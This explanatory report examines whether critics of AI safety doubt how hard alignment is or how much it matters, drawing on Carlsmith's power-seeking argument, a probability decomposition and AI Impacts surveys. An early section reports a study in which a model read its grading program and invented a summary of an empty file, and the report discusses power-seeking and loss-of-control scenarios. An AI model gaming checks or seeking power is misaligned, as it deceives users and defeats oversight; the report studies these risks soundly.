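# Do critics of AI safety mainly dispute how hard the problem is, or how much it matters?

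## What are safety researchers and their critics arguing about?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the field works on a problem that lies partly in the future, which is that systems far more capable than today's may be hard to align. Developers may fail to get these systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, and that failure could do great harm. Critics doubt that misaligned AI is a serious risk, or that it deserves special effort now. The worry about misaligned AI is about as old as computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and add that expert opinion on how likely people are to lose control of AI still "varies greatly".

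### What alignment means

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. In a clerical task, language models had to read a set of text files, each containing one task, and write all the answers to a single output file. One text file, which should have asked for a summary of an article, was empty. The instructions said that a program would mark the work by checking loosely that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the marking program and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. The answer met the stated requirements, but any employer would have wanted the model to report that the file was empty.

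The researchers call this specification gaming, which means taking an action that scores highly on the measure in place but that the developers or users did not intend. Every leading model they tested did it at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. Telling models not to exploit the flaw, or allowing them to give up on the task, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero. An invented summary does little harm, and alone it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

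A misaligned system competently pursues something its designer did not intend, while an incompetent system has the right objective but lacks the ability to achieve it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent rather than misaligned. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, and an incompetent one to an employee who gives a bad presentation. Alignment in this sense does not require complete agreement on values, so a cleaning robot can be aligned without knowing its owner's politics.

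Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Or a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

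Some misalignment is therefore likely in almost any system. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the case for alarm, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) notes that a system that valued drinking green tea slightly too highly would already count as misaligned. That would worry nobody, and the dispute is instead about misalignment so severe that a system would accept humanity's disempowerment to reach its goal.

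### The standard argument for risk

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument in six premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) contains a closely related chain. The same reasoning fits into five steps, some about difficulty and some about importance. Difficulty is the chance that ordinary development effort fails to align advanced AI. Importance is how much people would lose if developers built advanced AI and it was misaligned (the stakes), weighted by the chance that advanced AI arrives in the period considered.

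1. Advanced AI arrives. Developers become able to build systems that make plans, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, and they have strong incentives to do so. (Importance)
2. Its goals differ from ours. Aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to release. (Difficulty)
3. It seeks resources and survival, because these help with almost any goal. (Both)
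4. People cannot correct it, either by repairing the system or by shutting it down. (Both)
5. The loss is very large, and perhaps permanent. (Importance)

Step 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election can both use money, and both need to stay alive to succeed. On this view, the same is true of software that pursues goals.

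Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people conflate under the name "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help an agent reach many different goals. A stronger claim is that many kinds of agent will pursue power. The argument for risk depends on the strongest claim, that many kinds of agent will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in it but perhaps limited use for prediction, because without knowing what an agent wants, one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. The idea is more useful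 for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that most worries safety researchers.

If power is useful for nearly every goal, the problem matters more, because a system that works to keep its power is more dangerous than one that merely breaks. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the people cleaning it. The problem is also harder, because developers will find few useful goals that are safe to give a system, and a system with a dangerous goal has a reason to hide it.

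Step 4 separates a costly accident from a lasting one. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires power-seeking that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, and his fifth requires the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. Between the two, people have a good deal of room to notice and respond. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first. A person with that confidence might express the same belief by saying that alignment is easy, since ordinary work will repair the faults, or that the stakes are low, since no fault will get very far.

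The loss in step 5 is usually an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest example, but a future in which people survive with no say over what happens could also qualify. Thorstad lists grounds on which a philosopher might dispute even this step and deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic: good lives for people who would otherwise never exist may not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, or whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous.

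Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. In April 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, a figure he called highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, modest doubts about each step greatly reduce the total. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%, while five at 50% give about 3%. Two people can therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold without either rejecting any step, and readers can't tell from the final figures which steps they disagree about.

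### Who takes part

Safety researchers try to reduce risks from advanced AI, however large or small they think those risks are. They work at non-profits, university centres, government institutes and companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most machine-learning researchers work on something other than safety, and surveys are the main source for their opinions. Many have never encountered the argument in its technical form. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

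Critics have argued in print or in interviews that misaligned AI is not a serious risk, or that addressing it can wait. They include AI researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, and philosophers such as David Thorstad.

These groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of existential risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor belongs to the writing group. Contributors did not have to endorse the text, so the list is evidence that they collaborate but only weak evidence that they agree.

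Some people fit none of the usual camps. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) accepts that the stakes are very high but thinks much of what safety researchers do is counterproductive. He is deeply worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems with superhuman performance across most domains, because of the power it would confer, whether people or the systems themselves wield it. He doubts that alignment should be the goal because, he argues, alignment work makes AI products more attractive and so brings that power sooner.

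Critics also disagree with one another. Some expect no advanced AI for centuries, while others expect it and trust people to control it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. The survey includes the computer scientist Michael Littman. He approves of raising awareness but considers serious safety research on general AI futile until people understand what general AI is, and likens it to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are themselves worried about AI risk and sort objections by the mistake they see in each, so their survey is a better guide to the range of critics than to how good the critics' reasons are.

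### Different beliefs, similar advice

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander found that believers in AI risk and sceptics recommended similar things. He was answering press articles which claimed that real AI researchers did not share the fears of people like Elon Musk. He listed researchers who did take the risk seriously, then compared the two positions. The sceptics, he wrote, thought that "a couple of bright people" should start on "preliminary aspects of the problem", but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. He described the believers as making the same two points in reverse order.

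Alexander supported this with longer statements from well-known sceptics. LeCun had said that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very far off. He added that there was plenty of time, and cited Bengio, who has since become one of the most prominent people to warn of the risk. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Russell, on the other side, expected AI to succeed and to bring huge risks, and he too asked what people could do now. LeCun's remark suggests he had doubts about likelihood and timing, while Horvitz openly accepted that the stakes were high. Their advice was too similar to reveal these views on its own.

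Alexander sympathised with the believers and picked researchers who had made strong statements, so the list in his post cannot show how common their view was. He also acknowledged serious differences over how quickly to act. He thought these were mostly about the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI gains ability too fast for people to prepare once it has begun.

Agreement was also easy because the request was for only a couple of bright people to work on the problem. The organisations now working on it have gone far beyond that. The dispute is about how much extra work the problem deserves now, compared with other uses of the same effort. Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex in 2017 that most AI researchers in a new survey accepted the basic argument for risk, but few saw special value in working on it immediately.

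People can oppose extra work on AI safety for different reasons. One engineer may expect ordinary testing and repair to solve the problem. Another may think the problem is very hard but expect no advanced AI for a century. Both would reject the same grant proposal, but evidence that changed one engineer's mind might not change the other's. Philosophers and safety researchers call a belief a crux if changing it would change the person's conclusion. Do the critics' cruxes mostly concern how hard advanced AI is to align, or how much the problem matters?

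## How can difficulty be separated from importance?

It is easier to find a person's crux when each of their beliefs has its own number. Let *a* be the chance that advanced AI arrives in the period considered, *f* the chance that ordinary effort fails to align it, assuming it arrives, and *S* the stakes. Let *r* be the share of the failure risk that extra work would remove. Then:

- Expected loss = *a* × *f* × *S*
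- Value of extra work = *a* × *f* × *r* × *S*

Difficulty is *f*, the chance that ordinary effort fails to align advanced AI. Importance is *a* × *S*, the chance that advanced AI arrives multiplied by the stakes. Suppose *a* is 50% and *f* is 20%. The expected loss is then 10% of the stakes, and a new research programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth 1% of them. Whether the programme deserves priority depends on what the same money and people could achieve elsewhere.

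The words "assuming it arrives" matter because someone who thinks advanced AI is almost impossible can still think it would be very hard to align. People find such conditional judgements awkward. Carlsmith, who multiplied six conditional probabilities together, warns that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true.

### Four positions

Difficulty and importance can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

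| | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | Advanced AI is coming, failure would be disastrous, and ordinary effort will probably not prevent it. | Advanced AI would be very hard to align, but nobody will build it in any period worth planning for. |
| **Easy** | Advanced AI is coming and could do great harm, but developers will make it safe, as engineers do with bridges and aeroplanes. | AI will remain a limited tool, and ordinary testing will catch its faults. |

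The usual case for AI safety work belongs in the top left cell. Critics fall in all four cells, and some agree with the people they criticise about both difficulty and importance.

The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* on Issa Rice's wiki shows how easily the cells are confused. Rice files the view that human-level AI is impossible as a special case of "safety by default", the view that AI will turn out more or less aligned without special effort. Both views imply that there is nothing to worry about. But someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible sets *a* near zero, while someone who expects safety by default sets *f* near zero. A breakthrough in AI capabilities should therefore alarm only the first person.

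Several arguments on Rice's list don't fit in the table because they concern *r* or the other uses of the effort. One is that enough people already work on AI safety. Another is that campaigning for it draws more people into building powerful AI, or makes the race between developers worse. A third is that some other problem, such as engineered diseases, is more pressing. Rice considers only the last, opportunity cost, more than "totally weak", and notes that it is a separate argument only for someone who grants AI safety some importance, because anyone who gives it none already believes that something else matters more.

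### Two sceptics who agree by accident

Ana and Ben are the two engineers who would reject the same grant proposal, and their figures here are only illustrative. Ana trusts ordinary testing and repair, so her *f* is only 0.02, while her *a* is 0.9. Ben hardly expects advanced AI to arrive in the period, so his *a* is only 0.03, while his *f* is 0.6. Both get an expected loss of 0.018*S*.

| | *a* | *f* | Expected loss |
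|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018*S* |
| Ana, once persuaded that alignment is harder | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27*S* |
| Ben | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018*S* |
| Ben, once persuaded that advanced AI is likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54*S* |

Evidence on the crux multiplies Ana's estimate by 15 and Ben's by 30. Evidence on the other question changes their estimates very little. If Ana became convinced that advanced AI was certain to arrive, her expected loss would rise only from 0.018*S* to 0.02*S*. If Ben became convinced that alignment was certain to fail, his would rise to 0.03*S*. A safety researcher may therefore convince Ana that AI is improving fast, and Ben that models exploit flaws in their tests, and still leave both opposed to the grant.

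### Measuring the main disagreement

Most people who disagree about AI risk differ on more than one term, so identifying the main difference takes some care. Suppose Clara, a safety researcher, sets *a* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.6, while Dan, a critic, sets them at 0.3 and 0.06. They agree about the stakes, *S*, but Clara's expected loss is 0.54*S*, which is 30 times Dan's 0.018*S*.

We can change Dan's beliefs to Clara's one at a time and measure how much of the gap each change closes, but the result depends on the order. If Dan adopts Clara's *f* first, that closes 31% of the gap, and the two appear to disagree mostly about importance. If he adopts her *a* first and then her *f*, the change in *f* closes 93%, and they appear to disagree almost entirely about difficulty.

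Ratios avoid this problem. Clara's *a* is 3 times Dan's and her *f* is 10 times his, and 3 × 10 = 30 in either order. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that each term gets a share of the total:

log 30 = log 3 + log 10, or 1.48 = 0.48 + 1.00

Difficulty accounts for 1.00 of the 1.48 gap, or about 68%, and importance for the other 32%. In this sense, Clara and Dan disagree mainly about difficulty. 80,000 Hours uses the same method in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* to advise people on which problems to work on. It scores each problem on several factors, with every two extra points representing a tenfold difference, and adds up the scores.

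The method doesn't work if someone puts either chance at exactly zero, because zero is infinitely far from every other value on this scale. It also can't divide up a disagreement when the gaps cancel. Ana and Ben differ by a factor of 30 on each term, but in opposite directions, so their expected losses are equal.

A more serious problem appears when real estimates are compared. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, as described in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each figure below assumes that the earlier premises hold, and the superforecasters' figures are the group's medians from May 2023.

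| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced AI | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |

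Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5% and the superforecasters' to about 0.2%, a gap of roughly 25 times. The superforecasters' own estimate for the whole chain was 1%, so multiplying their medians exaggerates the gap. They thought advanced AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, and more likely to be hard to align. They were less worried because they expected people to contain the failures.

Whether that is a disagreement about difficulty depends on which premises difficulty covers. If it covers only the third, it accounts for about minus 12% of the gap, because the superforecasters' figure for that premise is the higher one. But ordinary effort could reasonably include finding and repairing faults after release. The fourth and fifth premises then also belong to *f*, and difficulty's share rises to 83%, even though the forecasts are the same. Anyone who divides up a real disagreement therefore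 has to say where containment goes, and it is clearest to list it separately.

### Two meanings of "important" and two of "hard"

The formula defines importance as *a* × *S*, which leaves difficulty out. Many people use the term "importance" more broadly. 80,000 Hours measures the scale of a problem by asking how much better the world would become if someone solved it. For alignment, the natural answer is the whole expected loss, *a* × *f* × *S*, which includes difficulty. Without changing her beliefs, Ana could call AI safety unimportant in this broad sense, because she expects developers to solve the problem anyway, and important but easy in the narrow sense.

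AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers separately whether the alignment problem is important, whether it is valuable to work on today, and how hard it is. A respondent like Ana could honestly answer the first question either way, which makes survey answers about importance harder to interpret.

"Hard" is ambiguous too. It can mean that ordinary effort will probably fail, which is a high *f*, or that extra effort would achieve little, which is a low *r*. The difference matters for funding, because a high *f* is a reason to put more money into a problem, while a low *r* is a reason to spend it on something else. 80,000 Hours scores the second quality as solvability, the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort could be expected to solve. Its example of a low score is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and which few institutes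 try to prevent. Many scientists believe ageing is very hard to solve, and 80,000 Hours counts this as a major reason against working on it now.

Solvability also depends on the work others are already doing. 80,000 Hours argues that when companies work on a problem for their own reasons, they will already have tried many of the promising approaches, so additional direct work makes slower progress. A critic could apply this argument to alignment, since a model that doesn't follow instructions is a poor product and companies therefore have a reason to fix it. That critic might accept a substantial *f* and still expect little from a new charity or grant programme.

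### Easy problems and hopeless ones

If *f* and *r* are connected, the value of extra work does not always rise with difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that extra work helps less the harder alignment is, so that *r* equals 1 − *f*. The value of extra work is then proportional to *f* × (1 − *f*), which is 0.25 at *f* = 0.5. The product falls to about 0.02 both at *f* = 0.02, where there is hardly any risk to remove, and at *f* = 0.98, where extra work can remove hardly any of the risk. An extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist would therefore place the same low value on extra work.

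Issa Rice's wiki lists the pessimist's version as the "doomer argument", that the situation is too bad for safety work to be worthwhile. It also gives a subtler variant. On optimistic views of AI, things will very likely go right without extra work, and on pessimistic views they will almost surely go wrong despite it. Someone who divided their belief equally between these views would put *f* at about 50%, apparently the best possible case for more work, yet would expect that work to achieve almost nothing. The argument depends on alignment being unlikely to fall in between, where it is hard but solvable and where safety research has most of its value.

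*r* measures only how far extra work reduces the chance of failure once advanced AI exists. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless can still try to lower *a* by campaigning for laws or treaties against building such systems. Michael Nielsen's worry that alignment work brings superintelligence sooner also concerns *a*, since that work could raise *a* by more than it lowers *f*.

How much should uncertainty about the difficulty of a problem reduce the value of working on it? Owen Cotton-Barratt addressed this in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He considered problems, such as finding a malaria vaccine, where nobody knows in advance how much work a solution will take. In his simplest model, the benefit from each extra dollar is

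*p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

*B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, *z* is the total spent so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time the total reaches some larger amount *y*. For nuclear fusion he supposed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the total reaches 100 times what has been spent so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each dollar returns about $22.

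The estimate depends on the logarithm of the resources needed, so it falls slowly as the problem gets harder. If fusion needed 10,000 times the resources for the same 50% chance, the logarithm would only double, and each dollar would still return about $11. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability often matters less than scale and neglect, provided that the problem is plausibly soluble and might be easy. The rule fails if a solution is probably impossible, as with a perpetual motion machine, because *p* is then tiny. It also fails if the problem is certain to take a very long time, like sending people to other stars, because the model no longer describes it.

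His result applies only partly to alignment. A fusion reactor is still useful if it comes twenty years late, but an alignment method is not useful if it comes after a misaligned system has taken control. For alignment, *p* would have to be the chance of success before advanced AI arrives, and a problem that needs 100 times more work than planned could easily remain unsolved by then.

### One per cent of a very large loss

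A low *f* does not by itself make the expected loss small. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he said so, people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The post accepts that "1% of huge is huge", but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become arguably 100 times less important.

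Both points are correct, because they answer different questions. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million, which would justify a great deal of effort. But if the chance fell from near certainty to 1%, alignment could still drop below other problems in priority. The post's candidates include how society can use advanced AI responsibly, how to keep it secure, and how to avoid mistreating AI systems that might be sentient.

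The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the first point in money. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. On that valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones derives a rule for how much to spend each year, relative to consumption:

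spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

He assumes a risk of 1% and a value of life equal to 180 years of consumption. He uses 0.01 for effectiveness, which means that a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The product is 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its output every year. His fuller model assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. Under those assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of output a year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. These calculations leave out future generations entirely, so a critic can't dismiss them just by denying that people who do not yet exist should count.

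However, Jones finds that spending nothing can be right when the risk is low and spending is ineffective. In his fuller model, with the other assumptions unchanged, the best amount reaches zero at a risk of about 0.25%. The effectiveness figures are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. The risk he models includes people using AI as a weapon as well as AI that escapes control.

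Ana and Ben both put the chance of misaligned advanced AI at 1.8%. If that outcome meant extinction, their estimate would be well above Jones's floor, and both should support heavy spending if Jones's assumptions about effectiveness are roughly right. To oppose it, they would have to argue that the money would not help or that misaligned AI would usually do much less harm than extinction, because a low *f* or a low *a* is not enough at these values.

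Critics sometimes answer that this is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a big enough reward makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile, and most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed. The objection is strong when the probability is tiny and someone has to imagine ever greater stakes to make up for it, but much weaker at 1%, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters.

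### When is "too far away"?

A value for *a* is meaningless without a date. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, and he noted that the main arguments do not depend on advanced AI arriving within any particular period. The choice of date still changes how important the problem appears. Suppose Ben gives advanced AI a 3% chance of arriving by 2070 but a 90% chance of arriving within 300 years. With the same beliefs, his expected loss is 0.018*S* over the shorter period and 0.54*S* over the longer one.

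Whether Ben should use the longer period depends partly on how he values later losses. Jones counts only people alive today. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left in a decade, so Jones reduces the value of that life from $10 million to $7.5 million if the danger is ten years off. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe two centuries away would take no years of life from anyone alive today. 80,000 Hours instead judges the scale of a problem mainly by its significance for future generations, and on that view extinction in 2300 is almost as serious as extinction in 2070.

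Someone who gives future people full weight can still say that advanced AI is too far away to work on, but the claim is then about *f* or *r*. A long wait gives ordinary research more time to succeed, which lowers *f*. It also makes today's work less useful, because nobody knows what the systems will look like. Michael Littman's airbag comparison is this kind of argument.

Cotton-Barratt suggests testing this by comparing a dollar spent on research now with a dollar invested for a year and then spent on research. Waiting earns interest, while working now may bring the solution a year sooner. An earlier solution is worth a lot for a disease that kills people every year, but very little for a danger two centuries away, because nobody needs the solution yet and the investor will be able to buy more research later. A critic who reasons like this can accept high values for *a*, *f* and *S* over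 the long run and still advise leaving the work to later researchers who have seen the machines.

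## What do large surveys of AI researchers find on each question?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, without selecting for safety researchers or critics. It asks them separately how important the AI safety problem is, how valuable it is to work on today, and how hard it is, so their answers show where researchers in general stop agreeing with the case for AI safety work.

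### Four rounds of the survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which was sent to everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2022 and received 738 responses. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to six venues and received 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to the rest. The wider sample should therefore not distort comparisons between years very much.

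AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

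| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

### The Russell questions

Before answering the three questions, respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces. Russell is concerned with machines that are very good at choosing actions to achieve an objective, not with machines becoming conscious. The objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. If it leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme, so that, in Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what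 you want". The argument also relies on instrumental convergence.

Each question had five possible answers.

| Question | Range of answers | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | "Not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field" | 41% very important, 13% among the most important |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | "Much less valuable" to "much more valuable" | Respondents did not generally rate it more valuable |
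| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | "Much easier" to "much harder" | 36% harder, 21% much harder |

In 2023, 54% of respondents gave the problem one of the two highest ratings for importance, and 57% gave it one of the two highest for difficulty. There was no similar support for working on it ahead of other problems. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022.

The gap already existed in 2016. AI Impacts reported that two thirds of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, but two thirds also thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. Since the same people answered both questions, at least a third must have held both views. By 2022, researchers rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than they had in 2016.

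Neither the fourth survey's announcement nor Portfolio reports any answers to the Russell questions, so the 2023 figures are the latest to go on.

The question about difficulty has two weaknesses. Respondents had just read that human values are very difficult to pin down, which may have nudged them towards "harder". It also asked them to compare alignment with other problems in AI, not to judge whether ordinary effort will fail to solve it. Ana, the engineer who trusts testing and repair, could answer that alignment is much harder than translation or image recognition and still give a very low *f*, because she expects companies to solve it before it does serious damage.

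In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to explain the true reasons for their choices in a way that users could understand. The survey also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave at least an even chance to every trait except taking actions to gain power, which is the one the standard argument for catastrophe most depends on. Researchers seem to think AI systems are more likely to be hard to understand than to try to take control.

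### Important and hard, but not worth more work today

Someone may call a problem important and unusually hard, yet not think it especially valuable to work on, because they think that advanced AI is too far away, that extra work would achieve little (a low *r*), or that enough people are working on the problem already. AI Impacts did not ask respondents which of these reasons they had.

Researchers build careers on problems they can make progress on. If a low *r* held respondents back, a safety researcher who tried to persuade them by stressing how hard alignment is would discourage them further.

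The prospects for progress may affect answers about importance. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it "crazy" that so few respondents placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field. A reply to his post quotes a different standard, that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack". By that standard, a respondent might call alignment unimportant because nobody knows how to start on it, while agreeing that failure would be terrible. Some apparent doubts about importance could therefore be doubts about *r*.

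### Do 70% want more safety research anyway?

In 2023, 70% of respondents said that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. That sounds like the support for prioritising the problem that was missing from the Russell answers. AI Impacts put the question to 167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023, so the early figures are less precise, but an increase of about 20 points is too large to be due to chance.

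The two results are compatible because the questions cover different things and make different comparisons. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI research whose main aim is to minimise the risks of AI, beyond what improving the systems already achieves. That includes work on problems unrelated to Russell's argument. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference to the results, which suggests that people already had a broad idea of safety research in mind. Someone who worries mostly about faked videos could want more safety research and still think alignment matters little.

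The question about safety research also has respondents judge whether society should give this research higher priority than it does now, without specifying what society would have to give up. The Russell question measures priority more directly because respondents must rank alignment against other problems in AI. The 70% shows that many researchers want more work on AI risks in general, but it is weaker evidence that they would move people or money from their own subjects to alignment.

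Wanting more safety research does not amount to wanting slower progress. In 2024, 34% of respondents said faster global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current speed, according to Portfolio.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the latter. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

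In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

This question removes *a* from the calculation, so Ben would have to answer it without counting his strong doubt that advanced AI will arrive. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The other 42% gave them a lower chance, and doubt about whether or when advanced AI will arrive cannot be their only reason for being less worried. They must expect alignment to succeed, people to contain the failures, or the damage to stop short of something like extinction. The survey does not show which of these they expect.

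Respondents also answered more direct questions about extinction. In one, they estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% of respondents had already given 10% or more in 2023, so a small shift was enough to move the median to the next round number. Across all wordings of the question, 51% gave 10% or more in 2024.

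AI Impacts also asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2023, 51% of them put the probability at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The four-point gap could be due to chance, since different people answered each version. Still, respondents don't appear to have estimated the probability of each cause and added them up.

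Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends the survey's figures in the group's *FAQ* on methods. She points out that respondents in 2023 answered four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the medians were all 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the figure doesn't depend on how one question was worded, but it doesn't show that the figure is accurate, since people can give the same rough guess to four similar questions.

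Other surveys of similar people give somewhat less alarming results. A separate team's 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median estimate of 2% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language using computers, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part in that survey, about 5% of its target population of 6,323.

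Michael's question combines disagreements that this report tries to separate. Someone could disagree because they expect no powerful AI this century, because they expect it to be well behaved, or because they think nuclear war would be worse than anything AI could do. The word "plausible" also sets no probability threshold, so a respondent who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance might say yes or no.

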